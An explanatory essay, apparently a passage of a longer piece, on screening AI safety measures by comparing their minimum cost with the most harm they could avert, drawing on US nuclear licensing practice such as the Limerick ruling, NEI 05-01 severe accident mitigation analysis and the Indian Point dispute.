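# Screening AI safety measures by the most harm they could avert

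## What the screen does and where it came from

Screening by maximum averted harm discards safety measures that cannot be worth their cost, before anyone studies how well they work. Regulators and engineers developed it for nuclear power plants in the United States. The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where published lists of possible safeguards now contain hundreds of entries.

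Suppose a company is about to release an AI system, and its analysts put the expected harm from one risk at $40 million. Someone proposes a safeguard that would cost at least $60 million. Even if the safeguard eliminated the risk, the net loss would be at least $20 million. If it removed only half the risk, the net loss would be at least $40 million. A year of careful testing could show how well the safeguard works, but no result would make it worth its cost, so the test is unnecessary.

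Expected harm is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then adding up the results. The $40 million might come from a 1% chance of a $3 billion loss, which contributes $30 million, and a 10% chance of a $100 million loss, which contributes $10 million. These figures are also invented. No single outcome in this example is a $40 million loss. There is an 89% chance of no loss, and any loss that does occur is either 2.5 or 75 times the expected harm.

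The baseline is the expected harm if the company keeps its existing safeguards but does not take the measure under review. For example, if a system with no protection would carry $100 million of expected harm, and filters and monitoring already remove $60 million of it, a new safeguard can avert at most the remaining $40 million.

Averted harm is the baseline minus the expected harm that remains once the measure is in place:

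averted harm = baseline − remaining expected harm

The remaining harm cannot fall below zero, so a measure can avert at most the whole baseline. This upper bound is the maximum averted harm. The screen compares it with the measure's minimum cost, a figure that the true cost is very unlikely to fall below. If the minimum cost is larger, the screen rejects the measure.

The screen is the first of two stages. Measures that pass go on to a full cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts estimate what each one would actually achieve and cost. Passing doesn't show that a measure is worthwhile. A $30 million safeguard against the same $40 million risk passes, but it would have to remove three quarters of the harm to break even, and only the full analysis can show whether it would. Rejection is more conclusive, but it depends on accurate estimates of the cost and the baseline harm. If the analysts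 had missed a pathway to harm and the true baseline were $100 million, they might have rejected a good safeguard.

### Worth its cost, or acceptable at all

The screen differs from a risk threshold, which is a limit on how much risk an organisation or regulator will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. These limits apply to the risk itself, regardless of which safeguard is being considered.

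The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a regulator capped expected harm for this kind of system at $10 million (again an invented figure). The system with a $40 million baseline would breach the cap, and the company could not excuse the breach by showing that a $60 million safeguard costs more than the harm it would avert. It would have to find a cheaper safeguard, hold the system back, or buy the $60 million one anyway. If the cap were $50 million, the system would pass, but a $1 million measure that removed $4 million of harm would still be worth buying.

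Whether a measure is worth its cost and whether the remaining risk is tolerable are not entirely separate questions, because whoever sets a risk threshold may have already taken cost into account. Koessler and colleagues list the weight to give mitigation costs among the trade-offs in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Still, a measure's failure to repay its cost does not show whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and a tolerable risk may still be cheap to reduce.

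### The Limerick decision

An American court faced much the same confusion in a dispute over the Limerick Generating Station, a nuclear plant about 25 miles from Philadelphia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, granted the plant a full-power licence without considering design changes that would reduce the effects of a severe accident, meaning one that substantially damages the reactor core. A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, challenged the licence under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions and the alternatives to them.

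The NRC in effect made a threshold argument. It had found under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, that the plant gave adequate protection to public health and safety, and it maintained that this finding left nothing further to consider. Judge Becker (1989), writing for the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, disagreed. Nothing in either statute allowed a finding of adequate protection to rule out the environmental review. The agency also could not rely on a general policy statement from 1985 that had excluded such design changes from individual licensing cases, because the statement did not amount to the careful consideration required by law. The court sent the question back to the NRC, which had to consider the alternatives but remained free to reject them.

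Earlier, through the 1970s, nuclear regulators left the worst class of accident out of environmental reviews because they thought it too improbable to matter. Becker recounts how they abandoned that position after a 1975 study indicated a higher risk of severe core accidents than experts had assumed, and after the partial core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979. The old filter considered only probability. A screen based on expected harm multiplies probability by the size of the loss, but it could also have failed if analysts had used the same low probabilities.

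That August, after the ruling, NRC staff issued a supplement to the *Final Environmental Statement related to the operation of Limerick Generating Station* (1989). They compared the estimated risk reduction from each design change with its cost, at a rate of $1,000 per person-rem averted (a person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over a population). Seven options passed, but two were already in place at the plant, and the staff saw no clear basis for concluding that further modifications were justified.

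The staff relied partly on a newer study by the utility, which gave accident frequencies and radiation doses about four times lower than their own estimates. They had not verified those figures, although they were convinced that plant improvements had lowered the risk. So the options that passed the first test failed the second partly because of unverified estimates from the company that would have had to pay for them. The conclusion may still be right, but its reliance on those estimates is a weakness.

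### From a court ruling to a written method

The Limerick staff estimated what each option would achieve. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis* (2005), numbered NEI 05-01, contains the more generous version, which assumes every option works perfectly. The Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, wrote the document for companies applying to renew the licences of existing plants. A SAMA is a candidate safety improvement, including new hardware, procedures or training, that could prevent core damage or limit its consequences.

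NEI 05-01 defines the "maximum benefit" as the money value of a SAMA that eliminated all severe accident risk at the plant. Phase I is a coarse screen whose stated purpose is to limit the number of candidate SAMAs that need detailed analysis. NEI 05-01 suggests five grounds for dropping a candidate: it costs too much, it does not apply to the plant's design, the plant already has it, it overlaps with another candidate, or it concerns a system with negligible influence on risk. Phase II is a cost-benefit analysis of the remaining candidates.

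The Institute's example of excessive cost is an additional buried power line from off site. An analyst can drop it without estimating its cost, because the cost obviously exceeds the maximum benefit. The Institute sensibly adds that, before giving up on the goal, the analyst should consider cheaper ways of getting much of the same protection, such as portable generators or temporary connections. The screen rejects only a particular measure at a particular cost, so a cheaper version may well pass.

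In the Nuclear Energy Institute's worked example, the maximum benefit is $880,922, which combines the money values of radiation doses, property damage, cleanup and replacement power. The NRC's later *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance* puts the cost of each hardware change at several hundred thousand to a few million dollars, and of each procedure change at several tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. With a limit like the one in the example, the screen would immediately reject many hardware changes but pass most procedure changes. This fits the Institute's remark that past analyses had tended to favour procedure changes and minimal hardware changes.

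On 14 August 2007, the NRC staff recommended a revised edition of NEI 05-01 in the *Notice of Availability of the Final License Renewal Interim Staff Guidance LR-ISG-2006-03* (2007). They did so because several companies had faced long lists of follow-up questions and concluded that they did not understand what the staff wanted to see. The staff reported that applications following the guidance were better and needed fewer such questions. The notice imposed no new requirement.

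The NRC's later guidance lists the same Phase I criteria and notes that applicants used them in most licence-renewal and new-reactor applications that required a SAMA analysis. It is stricter in that an analyst who drops a candidate for excessive cost should give a dollar value to justify the decision. That looks like an improvement, since outsiders can't easily check a claim that something is "obviously too expensive".

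### Where AI stands

A search of published material found no AI developer or regulator that applies this screen by name. That is weak evidence about actual practice, because a company can drop an expensive safeguard for this reason and never publish its reasoning. The closest published work on AI is a set of break-even and willingness-to-pay analyses by RAND, a US research organisation, and by the economist Charles Jones.

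Public commitments have concentrated on thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues found that, as of June that year, companies had defined their thresholds by what a model can do (capability thresholds) and did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm (risk thresholds). The researchers' main reservation about using risk thresholds directly is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

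The same objection applies to the screen, whose baseline is itself a risk estimate. But that estimate can be less accurate than one used with a threshold, which must be accurate enough to show whether the risk is above or below the threshold. For the screen, analysts need only a figure that the true baseline is very unlikely to exceed, and even a loose one will do if the measure is expensive enough. If nobody can defend any upper figure, the screen gives no grounds for rejecting any measure.

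There are enough possible measures that some first filter is needed. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. It counts any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk as a mitigation. The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 of the entries.

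| Category | Mitigations |
|---|---|
| Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring | 295 |
| Governance and oversight | 248 |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 |
| Technical and security measures | 101 |
| Not classified | 16 |

Suppose a full cost-benefit analysis takes two working weeks per measure and a coarse check takes one hour. One analyst would need about 32 years to analyze the whole catalogue, but only about 21 weeks to check it. If the check removed a third of the entries, it would save 554 weeks of analysis. Even if it removed far fewer, it would save more time than it took.

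The catalogue is not ready for screening. Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not evaluate the effectiveness, cost or interaction effects of the measures. The screen does not require effectiveness, but someone would have to supply a minimum cost for each entry. This will be hard for some entries in the unclassified group, such as "safety culture" and "avoiding hype". Many entries also do not specify which risk they address. An analyst can still compare these with the total baseline, which is the crudest form of the screen, but cannot work out a tighter limit until someone specifies the risk.

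Some entries in the catalogue could be removed without any money figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier edition of the catalogue, points out that not every organisation is vulnerable to, or accountable for, every AI risk. Many entries will therefore not apply to a given developer, just as many SAMAs do not apply to a given reactor. Entries are also likely to overlap, since the source documents use terms such as "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for different activities.

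The list is also getting longer. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started from 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, extracted the responses described in 6,893 of them, and added four categories and nine subcategories to the MIT scheme. One of the new categories, "Avoidance & Denial", covers responses that no one would want to screen as safeguards.

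## The rule, and when it can be trusted to reject a measure

Let B be the baseline, R the expected harm that remains once a measure is in place, and C the measure's true cost. If the measure does nothing except reduce harm, then

net value = (B − R) − C

R cannot be negative, so the averted harm, B − R, is at most B. Nobody knows B or C exactly, so analysts replace B with a deliberately high figure and C with the minimum cost. Both replacements can only make the measure look better:

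net value ≤ B − C ≤ maximum averted harm − minimum cost

If the last expression is negative, the measure loses money however well it works, and analysts can reject it.

Some measures also do harm. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a procedure change that exposes plant staff to more radiation. R is then larger than the analysts supposed, perhaps larger than B, and the measure is worth even less. The inequality still holds, so overlooking a harmful side effect cannot cause a false rejection.

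The NRC states the rule in the same form. Analysts subtract a SAMA's cost from the maximum benefit and drop the SAMA if the result is negative. If the result is positive, the SAMA is only "potentially cost beneficial" and may go on to further screening.

We can conclude very little from a positive result. Suppose the invented company with a $40 million baseline is considering two safeguards at $5 million each. One would remove half the harm, for a net gain of $15 million, and the other would remove 1% of it, for a net loss of $4.6 million. Both pass with the same margin, $35 million. Ranking measures by that margin would be misleading, because a $100,000 safeguard with no effect would rank above both.

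### Packages of measures

Safeguards often work better in combination, so it may seem risky to reject them one at a time. Perhaps a $60 million safeguard does nothing alone but would remove the entire risk when combined with a $3 million one. The rejection is still correct. Take any package that contains the expensive safeguard. If costs add up and none is negative, the package costs at least as much as that safeguard alone. It also cannot avert more harm than there is. So if the safeguard costs more than the whole baseline,

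cost of package ≥ cost of safeguard > B ≥ harm averted by package

and the package loses money. Here it would cost $63 million to avert at most $40 million.

The proof holds however the measures' effects combine, so it covers even this extreme case, but it depends on comparing the safeguard with the whole baseline. A pathway limit gives no such guarantee, because some measures work only together.

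The assumptions about cost need more care, because one measure can make another cheaper. Suppose most of the $60 million is wages for people who review suspicious conversations, and a $5 million sorting tool would reduce the safeguard's cost to $20 million. The two together would cost $25 million instead of $65 million, and may well be worth buying. To avoid wrongly rejecting a measure in such cases, analysts should set its minimum cost at the lowest figure it could have in any package the company might realistically adopt.

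The proof also fails when a measure saves money, but the consequences are less serious. Suppose the company pairs a $50 million safeguard with a change that saves $15 million. The package costs $35 million net, so it could come out $5 million ahead. But the change alone would come out at least $15 million ahead, as long as it does not increase the risk, so the company would still do better without the safeguard.

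Measures that pass separately can fail as a group. If the most harm that could be averted is $40 million, three safeguards at $15 million each would all pass, but buying all three would cost $45 million and lose at least $5 million. Analysts should therefore also screen the total cost, and recalculate the baseline after each adoption. The Nuclear Energy Institute notes that addressing some severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMAs) may make the remaining ones less important. If the company adopts a safeguard that removes $30 million of harm, only $10 million is left, so a $15 million safeguard that passed before would now fail.

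### The same people, period and prices

The comparison is valid only if the cost and the harm cover the same things. For sites with several reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute tells applicants to state both per site or both per reactor. Suppose the $880,922 maximum benefit in its worked example applies to each of two reactors, which could share an improvement costing a hypothetical $1.2 million. The improvement would fail if its full cost were compared with the maximum benefit for one reactor, but it passes when compared with the total for both, about $1.76 million.

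AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company may build one monitoring system and use it for every model it runs. If analysts charge the whole cost to a single model, they may reject a system that would more than repay its cost across all of them. Analysts should also count losses and costs for the same group of people, whichever group they choose.

Comparing cost and harm over different periods can distort the result just as badly. A $60 million safeguard that lasts five years fails when compared with one year's expected harm of $40 million. It passes when compared with the expected harm over all five years, which is $200 million before discounting future losses.

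Period and price level both came up at Indian Point, a nuclear plant with two operating reactors in Buchanan, New York. In 2016 the NRC's commissioners ordered further tests of the plant's SAMA analysis. The staff then asked Entergy, the operator, to correct its figure for the value of property in the surrounding region. Vitale (2017) explained on Entergy's behalf, in *Updated Response to Request for Additional Information*, that the company had used a database from 1997 and was now raising the figure to 2005 values to match the rest of the analysis. Out-of-date property prices make the harm look too small, which can cause a false rejection. Out-of-date prices for a safeguard are much less of a problem, since they make it look cheap and help it pass.

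The period changed because Entergy agreed in January 2017 to close the plant early. It cut the proposed renewal from 20 years for each reactor to 11 years for one and 10 for the other, which left fewer years of accident risk to avert. Entergy did not redo its population forecast, which ran to 2035, though it expected fewer people to live nearby at the earlier closing dates. This shortcut is harmless in a screen because a larger population raises the estimate of harm.

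### Benefits outside the risk under review

So far we have assumed that a measure only reduces harm. Many safeguards also make a system more reliable, reassure customers or teach the developer something useful. Their net value is the averted harm plus these side benefits, minus the cost, so the limit must also include a figure that the side benefits are very unlikely to exceed.

Suppose the $60 million safeguard is a monitoring system that would also prevent up to $15 million in losses from ordinary outages and keep up to $10 million of business the company would otherwise lose. These benefits raise the limit from $40 million to $65 million, so the system passes. An analyst who left them out would have rejected a system that could be worth up to $5 million more than it costs.

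The nuclear method is weak on this point because the NRC's formula counts only averted losses from severe accidents as benefits. The Nuclear Energy Institute acknowledges that an analysis may leave out changes in maintenance and operating costs, which can fall as well as rise, and concludes that even measures that pass every test are only potentially worthwhile. This omission matters more for a measure that fails, because analysts may never look at it again.

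Knowledge is the hardest side benefit to value. A trial of a monitoring system might show a developer how people misuse its models, and so help it improve the safeguards on every later model. If nobody can defend an upper limit on what that knowledge is worth, analysts should not reject the trial on cost. Applied too broadly, this exception would make the screen useless, because people learn something from almost any safeguard. A reasonable compromise is to count knowledge only where someone can name a decision it might change, and then to estimate generously what a better decision would be worth.

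Double counting is a lesser worry because it cannot cause a false rejection. If analysts include lost business in the baseline and then count it again as customer trust, the limit will be too high and the screen will reject fewer measures.

### Which way the estimates should err

If analysts use their best estimates of both cost and harm, a measure that narrowly fails could easily be worthwhile. They should therefore use a high estimate of harm and a low estimate of cost.

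Nuclear analysts keep cost estimates low by leaving out some expenses. According to the NRC, they omit maintenance and the price of replacement electricity while a plant installs the change, so that more SAMAs stay under consideration. The Nuclear Energy Institute says they may also omit unforeseen obstacles, inflation since an earlier estimate, and the extra cost of altering a finished plant instead of a design on paper.

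The estimates of harm are less reliable. The Nuclear Energy Institute cites an NRC estimate that the 95th percentile for core damage frequency, which the true frequency has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is typically two to five times the mean. In the worked example, those factors would raise the maximum benefit from $880,922 to between $1.8 million and $4.4 million. A $2 million hardware change would fail at the original figure but pass at the top of that range. An additional emergency diesel generator, which the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland priced at more than $20 million, would fail across the whole range and pass only if the original figure were more than 22 times too low.

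The Nuclear Energy Institute tells applicants to test how their results change under other assumptions, such as a longer period or a lower discount rate (the annual rate at which analysts mark down future sums). For several of these tests, it says applicants don't need to repeat the first-stage screen because the maximum benefit already contains enough margin, but it offers no calculation to support this. One test lowers the discount rate from 7% to 3%. In the institute's own example, that would raise the maximum benefit to roughly $1.2 million, enough to reverse the rejection of a measure that costs $1 million.

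Still, the claim is probably right for most candidates. The rule assumes that each measure removes all of the risk, when most would remove only a little, and this leaves a margin for error in the baseline. Suppose analysts estimate a baseline of $40 million and reject a $60 million safeguard. If the safeguard would remove 10% of the harm, rejecting it is a mistake only if the true baseline is above $600 million. If it would remove 90%, rejecting it is a mistake once the true baseline is above about $67 million. So the most effective measures have the least protection against an underestimated baseline, and they are also the worst ones to lose.

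The main dispute at Indian Point was over estimates of clean-up time and cost, which help determine both the maximum benefit and the results of the full analysis. According to *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*, a post by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, the panel hearing the case had accepted the figures without the original analysis behind them. The commissioners overruled the panel. WAMC, a regional radio station, reported that the inputs followed a 1990 NRC document that the whole industry used. If they were too low, analysts could have been rejecting good measures at many plants.

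Entergy reran its model with the highest values the software allowed for heavy contamination, which were one year of clean-up and $100,000 per resident. The highest figure in the Nuclear Energy Institute's sample inputs is $12,754 per resident. Vitale reported that none of the new runs added any potentially cost-beneficial SAMAs over the shortened renewal period. The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (2018) later noted that the early closure affected only one of its conclusions, which was about groundwater. Using the highest available value is a sensible way to make an estimate err high, but a software limit doesn't prove that nothing worse could happen.

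### When it pays to skip the full analysis

Even careful analysts will sometimes reject a good measure. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much a full analysis costs. Suppose it costs $50,000, and a wrongly rejected measure would have been worth $10 million net. (All the dollar figures in this calculation are invented.) Let p be the probability that a rejection is a mistake. Skipping the analysis saves $50,000 for certain but has an expected loss of p × $10 million, so it pays only while

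p × $10,000,000 < $50,000

or p < 0.5%. At that rate, 200 rejections would save $10 million in analysis, and the one mistake expected among them would cost the same amount.

This assumes that a full analysis would have caught every mistake. If it would have caught only 80% of them, the break-even error rate rises to 0.625%. The value of the lost measure usually affects the break-even rate more. If each mistake cost $100 million, the rate would be only 0.05%.

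Error rates this low are very hard to confirm by checking past decisions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of rejections are mistakes, analysts would have to pick about 600 rejected measures at random, analyse each one fully and find no mistakes. At $50,000 per analysis, that would cost $30 million. In practice, analysts have to base their confidence on how far a measure's cost exceeds the limit. They can safely drop a generator that costs 22 times the limit, but they should probably send a measure that costs 1.1 times the limit to full analysis.

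The NRC faced a larger version of this decision in 1999, when the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned it to drop the SAMA requirement from licence renewals. In *Denial of Petition (PRM 51-7) for Rulemaking to Delete the Requirement*, Travers (2000) recommended refusing on behalf of the agency's staff. The staff had also considered a study that might settle the question for all plants at once, which would make separate analyses unnecessary. They estimated that the study would take about two staff-years and $700,000, and that writing the rule would then take another 1 to 1.5 staff-years. They concluded that the study was not worth the cost because it might not succeed.

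Travers also mentions that SAMA reviews at Calvert Cliffs and Arkansas Nuclear One had found several cost-beneficial improvements. If the NRC had already exempted those plants, no one would have been required to look for those improvements. Two plants are too few to estimate an error rate, but these findings are a good reason to be wary of rejecting a whole category of measures in one decision.

### The bias towards cheap measures

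One objection is that the screen removes only expensive measures. It would reject a $50 million safeguard that would eliminate 95% of a $40 million risk, but pass a $30,000 training course that achieves almost nothing. After screening, the list may contain mostly cheap, weak measures.

The individual decisions are still correct. The safeguard would avert $38 million in harm at a cost of $50 million, and the training course still has to go through the full analysis. The bias becomes harmful if a company treats the list of measures that pass the screen as its safety plan, or if its analysts spend so long on trivial measures that nobody looks for a better way to reduce the main risk.

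The usual reply is to look for a cheaper version of the rejected measure, as the Nuclear Energy Institute advises. The NRC did something similar when it studied backup power for hydrogen igniters, devices that burn off hydrogen during an accident before it can damage the building around the reactor. Its cost estimates included a diesel generator installed in advance, and a related NRC analysis priced an off-the-shelf portable generator as a low-cost alternative. An AI company could do the same. A company that cannot justify $60 million to have people review every suspicious conversation might find that reviewing the most worrying tenth costs $6 million and keeps much of the protection (these figures are also invented).

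This reply works only if someone carries out the search. Under a Nuclear Energy Institute rule, an applicant that has not evaluated any SAMA for one of the plant's main sources of risk must explain why reducing that risk further would not be worth the cost. A similar rule for AI would require developers to account for each major risk, even after they had rejected every measure on their original list.

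It also helps to start with the cheapest version of a measure. The Nuclear Energy Institute points out that if two measures offer similar protection and the cheaper one is not worth its cost, the more expensive one cannot be either. But the cheaper one may be worth its cost even if the more expensive one is not.

Screening by benefit instead of cost would create the opposite bias. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Model SLR New and Significant Assessment Approach for SAMA* (2019) helps plants applying for a further renewal decide whether new information matters to their earlier SAMA analysis. It treats the information as potentially significant only if some measure would reduce the maximum benefit by at least half. As a general screen, that test would reject many worthwhile, low-cost measures. In the $880,922 example, a $10,000 procedure that removed a tenth of the risk would fail the test,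 even though it would avert about $88,000 of harm, nearly nine times its cost.

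## The nuclear calculation step by step

The $880,922 maximum benefit in the Nuclear Energy Institute's worked example is an estimate of what severe accidents would cost, on average, over 20 more years of operation at a hypothetical plant. Analysts first work out the average harm per year. They then convert 20 years of that harm into a present value and double the result to allow for fires, earthquakes and other events that the main model leaves out.

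The yearly averages come from a risk model with three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the reactor core would suffer damage. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would escape, how soon and how often. Level 3 combines those estimates with data on local weather, population, property values and evacuation plans to estimate radiation doses and economic losses in the surrounding region, usually out to 50 miles.

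The example assumes one core-damage accident per million years of operation, an average dose of 9 person-rem a year to people outside the plant, and average off-site economic losses of $21,000 a year. These averages are low only because an accident is so unlikely. Dividing them by the accident frequency gives 9 million person-rem and $21 billion per accident.

### Discounting 20 years of risk

An accident could happen in any year of the renewed licence, and the method gives less weight to later years. It does this with a single factor:

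C = [1 − exp(−rt)] / r

Here r is the yearly discount rate, t is the number of years, and exp is the exponential function. C is the present value of $1 a year, paid steadily for t years. At 7% over 20 years,

C = [1 − exp(−1.4)] / 0.07 = 10.76 years

Without discounting, C would be 20. The method therefore counts 20 years of risk as if it were a little under 11.

The 7% rate is an estimate of the average before-tax return on private investment. US government guidance also calls for a 3% rate, which reflects the after-tax return on ordinary savings. The Nuclear Energy Institute uses 7% for the main calculation and 3% as a test. It describes 7% as conservative because utilities usually estimate costs with rates between 11% and 15%.

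That argument is weak when the purpose is to find an upper limit. A lower rate makes future accidents count for more, so 3% is the cautious choice. Also, most of the losses in the example would fall on the plant's neighbours, and the return a utility expects on its investments has little bearing on how much those losses matter.

### The four losses

The first loss is radiation exposure off site. At $2,000 per person-rem,

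9 person-rem a year × $2,000 × 10.76 years = $193,680

Off-site economic losses include evacuation, temporary housing, decontamination, ruined crops and property that people have to abandon:

$21,000 a year × 10.76 years = $225,960

The other two losses occur at the plant itself. The method assumes that workers would receive 3,300 person-rem soon after an accident and another 20,000 during a ten-year clean-up. With one accident per million years, the expected costs are

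immediate dose: $2,000 × 3,300 × 0.000001 × 10.76 = $71

long-term dose: $2,000 × 20,000 × 0.000001 × 10.76 × 0.719 = $310

The extra factor of 0.719 discounts the long-term doses back to the date of the accident, because workers would receive them over ten years. The two figures add up to $381.

On-site economic losses are the costs of clean-up and replacement electricity. Clean-up would cost $1.5 billion over ten years, which has a present value of $1.08 billion at the time of the accident. Multiplying this present value by 10.76 years gives 11.6 billion dollar-years. Multiplying that by the number of accidents per year gives a cost in dollars.

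For replacement electricity, the method starts from $120 million a year for a 910-megawatt plant and scales it up to $135 million for the 1,023-megawatt plant in the example. Calling that yearly figure A, analysts apply two formulas in turn:

cost of one accident = (A / r) × [1 − exp(−rt)]² = $1.09 billion

cost over the whole period = (cost of one accident / r) × [1 − exp(−rt)]² = 8.84 billion dollar-years

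Adding the cost of clean-up and multiplying by the accident frequency gives $20,440. The calculation assumes that the plant never restarts, which raises the estimate of harm, because repairing the plant would cost about a fifth as much as replacing its power.

At low discount rates, the replacement-power formula gives future costs less weight as the rate falls, when it should give them more. At 3%, this part of the total drops from about $8,840 to about $6,200, and at rates near zero it almost disappears. The error is trivial in this example, but it could matter at a plant where accidents are more likely.

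| Loss | Present value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site economic losses | $225,960 | 51.3% |
| Off-site radiation exposure | $193,680 | 44.0% |
| On-site economic losses | $20,440 | 4.6% |
| On-site radiation exposure | $381 | 0.1% |
| Total | $440,461 | 100% |

These proportions depend heavily on the plant. Sample tables in the same document show 44.4 core-damage accidents per million years, 38 person-rem a year off site and $254,000 a year in off-site economic losses. These figures are only illustrations and may not all describe the same plant, but the same formulas would give a total of about $4.5 million, a fifth of it from on-site losses. Doubling that would give a maximum benefit of about $9 million, ten times the figure in the worked example. An analyst who used another plant's limit could easily reject good measures.

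### Doubling for fires and earthquakes

The calculation so far covers accidents that begin with a failure in the plant's own systems. It leaves out "external events", which include earthquakes, floods, high winds and, despite the name, fires inside the plant. Many plants have only rough estimates of these risks, so analysts scale up the total instead of modelling each risk in full.

In the Nuclear Energy Institute's illustration, a quick method for studying fires gives 27 core-damage accidents per million years. The method deliberately overestimates, and NRC staff have accepted that a realistic figure may be three times lower, or 9 per million. The plant's own systems contribute 8 per million. Because the two figures are about the same size, analysts may multiply the total by two:

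$440,461 × 2 = $880,922

The exact multiplier is 17/8, or 2.125, which would raise the maximum benefit to about $936,000. A second version of the illustration adds a small allowance for earthquakes, which raises the multiplier to about 2.2 and the maximum benefit to about $980,000. The Institute rounds both multipliers down to two. Rounding down is reasonable for a best estimate, but analysts should round up for a screen.

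Dividing the fire estimate by three has a much larger effect. Keeping the original 27 per million would make the multiplier about 4.4 and the maximum benefit about $1.9 million. This would probably overstate the risk, but in a screen that is safer than understating it.

The calculation may have no figure for earthquake risk, because one common type of study checks whether equipment would survive a strong earthquake but does not estimate how often an earthquake would damage the core. The method then treats the remaining earthquake risk as low once the plant has dealt with the weak points, and uses the fire estimate for all external events. It also assumes that accidents from different causes do the same harm on average, but an earthquake that blocked the evacuation routes could do much more.

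### What the first stage removes

After calculating the maximum benefit, analysts go through the list of candidate improvements. They may drop a candidate on any of five grounds, and the Nuclear Energy Institute gives an example of each.

| Ground for dropping a candidate | Example |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | Accumulators (pressure tanks) for the flow control valves of turbine-driven feedwater pumps, at a plant where motors operate those valves |
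| Already implemented | New breakers to help shut down the reactor, at a plant whose control room already has a separate shutdown system |
| Combined with a similar candidate | A new water supply for pump seals, where an existing test pump could do the job |
| Excessive cost | An additional buried power line from off site |
| Very low benefit | More reliable air compressors, at a plant where compressor failures hardly affect the risk |

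Only the test for excessive cost uses the maximum benefit, and an analyst may apply that test without a cost estimate when the answer is obvious. The compressor example uses similar reasoning without money figures. If perfectly reliable compressors would leave the risk unchanged, a more reliable compressor cannot be worth studying.

A sample list of candidates illustrates the advice to look for cheaper alternatives. An additional emergency diesel generator is eliminated because it would cost more than $20 million, but a portable battery charger, a portable generator and a contingency plan for work in the switchyard remain. These would also help during a loss of electrical power, though probably not as much as the diesel generator.

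The screen sometimes passes measures it should reject. Another sample table lists measures that had reached the second stage, including a large concrete crucible to hold molten core debris. The crucible would cost more than $100 million and bring a benefit of $640,000.

Applicants should report how many candidates they dropped on each ground, but they may keep the full list at the plant because the Nuclear Energy Institute considers it too long and of limited value to NRC reviewers. Leaving out the list makes false rejections harder to find. A reviewer who sees only how many candidates were too expensive cannot tell whether one of them had a cheaper version.

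### How other assumptions change the limit

Applicants test their results by varying the evacuation speed, the discount rate and the period. Where necessary, they allow for recent changes to the plant and for faults that outside reviewers found in the risk model. They also multiply the benefits by an uncertainty factor, typically between two and five.

The period matters because a measure could start to reduce risk before the renewed licence begins. The standard 20 years assumes that the plant waits until then to install it. The NRC has asked several plants to also test a longer period, typically 25 years or more, which runs from the date of the analysis to the end of the renewed licence.

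Recalculating the worked example shows how much each assumption matters. The table also includes a higher value per person-rem, which is not one of the Institute's tests.

| Change to the worked example | Maximum benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $880,922 |
| 25 years instead of 20 | About $973,000 |
| 3% discount rate instead of 7% | About $1.23 million |
| $4,000 per person-rem instead of $2,000 | About $1.27 million |
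| Uncertainty factor of 2 | About $1.76 million |
| Uncertainty factor of 5 | About $4.40 million |

A hypothetical measure with a minimum cost of $1.2 million fails in the original example. It would still fail with five more years, because discounting at 7% gives those years little weight. It would pass with any other change in the table.

The value per person-rem is a policy choice, and regulators have changed it. NRC staff used $1,000 in the 1989 Limerick review, and the worked example uses $2,000. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, an appendix to its cost-benefit guidance, includes a study of filtered vents for reactor buildings with results at both $2,000 and $4,000.

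In the worked example, the maximum benefit depends on this value as follows:

maximum benefit = $492,800 + 194.06 × value per person-rem

The fixed part covers economic losses, which do not depend on the price of radiation exposure. The limit would be about $687,000 at the old Limerick rate and about $1.5 million at $5,200. The $1.2 million measure passes once the price exceeds about $3,644. An old rejection may therefore no longer hold, even if the plant and the measure have not changed.

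Testing one assumption at a time can also understate how high the limit might be. A 3% rate and $4,000 per person-rem would together give about $1.77 million. Adding an uncertainty factor of two to five would raise that to $3.5–8.8 million, the top of which is ten times the original result. Not every analyst would accept all three changes, but none is far-fetched.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's sample results are more reassuring, because none of the 15 measures becomes worthwhile under either of two alternative sets of assumptions. But those assumptions raise most of the estimated benefits by no more than about 40%. Better ventilation for the rooms that house the emergency diesel generators would cost $1 million, and its estimated benefit rises from $470,000 to at most $640,000. Multiplying the original $470,000 by an uncertainty factor of 2.2, near the bottom of the usual range, would have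 made the ventilation worth its cost.

### The dispute over Indian Point

Off-site economic losses are the largest item in the worked example, and they depend on how long cleanup after an accident would take and what it would cost. New York State and Entergy, the operator of the Indian Point nuclear plant, argued about both for years. The plant was 24 miles north of New York City, and more than 17 million people lived within 50 miles of it.

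In November 2007, seven months after Entergy applied to renew the licences, New York argued that the company had underestimated the cost of decontaminating the New York metropolitan area. The State of New York's *Petition for Review of Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Decision LBP-13-13* (2014) sets out the case it later took to the NRC's commissioners.

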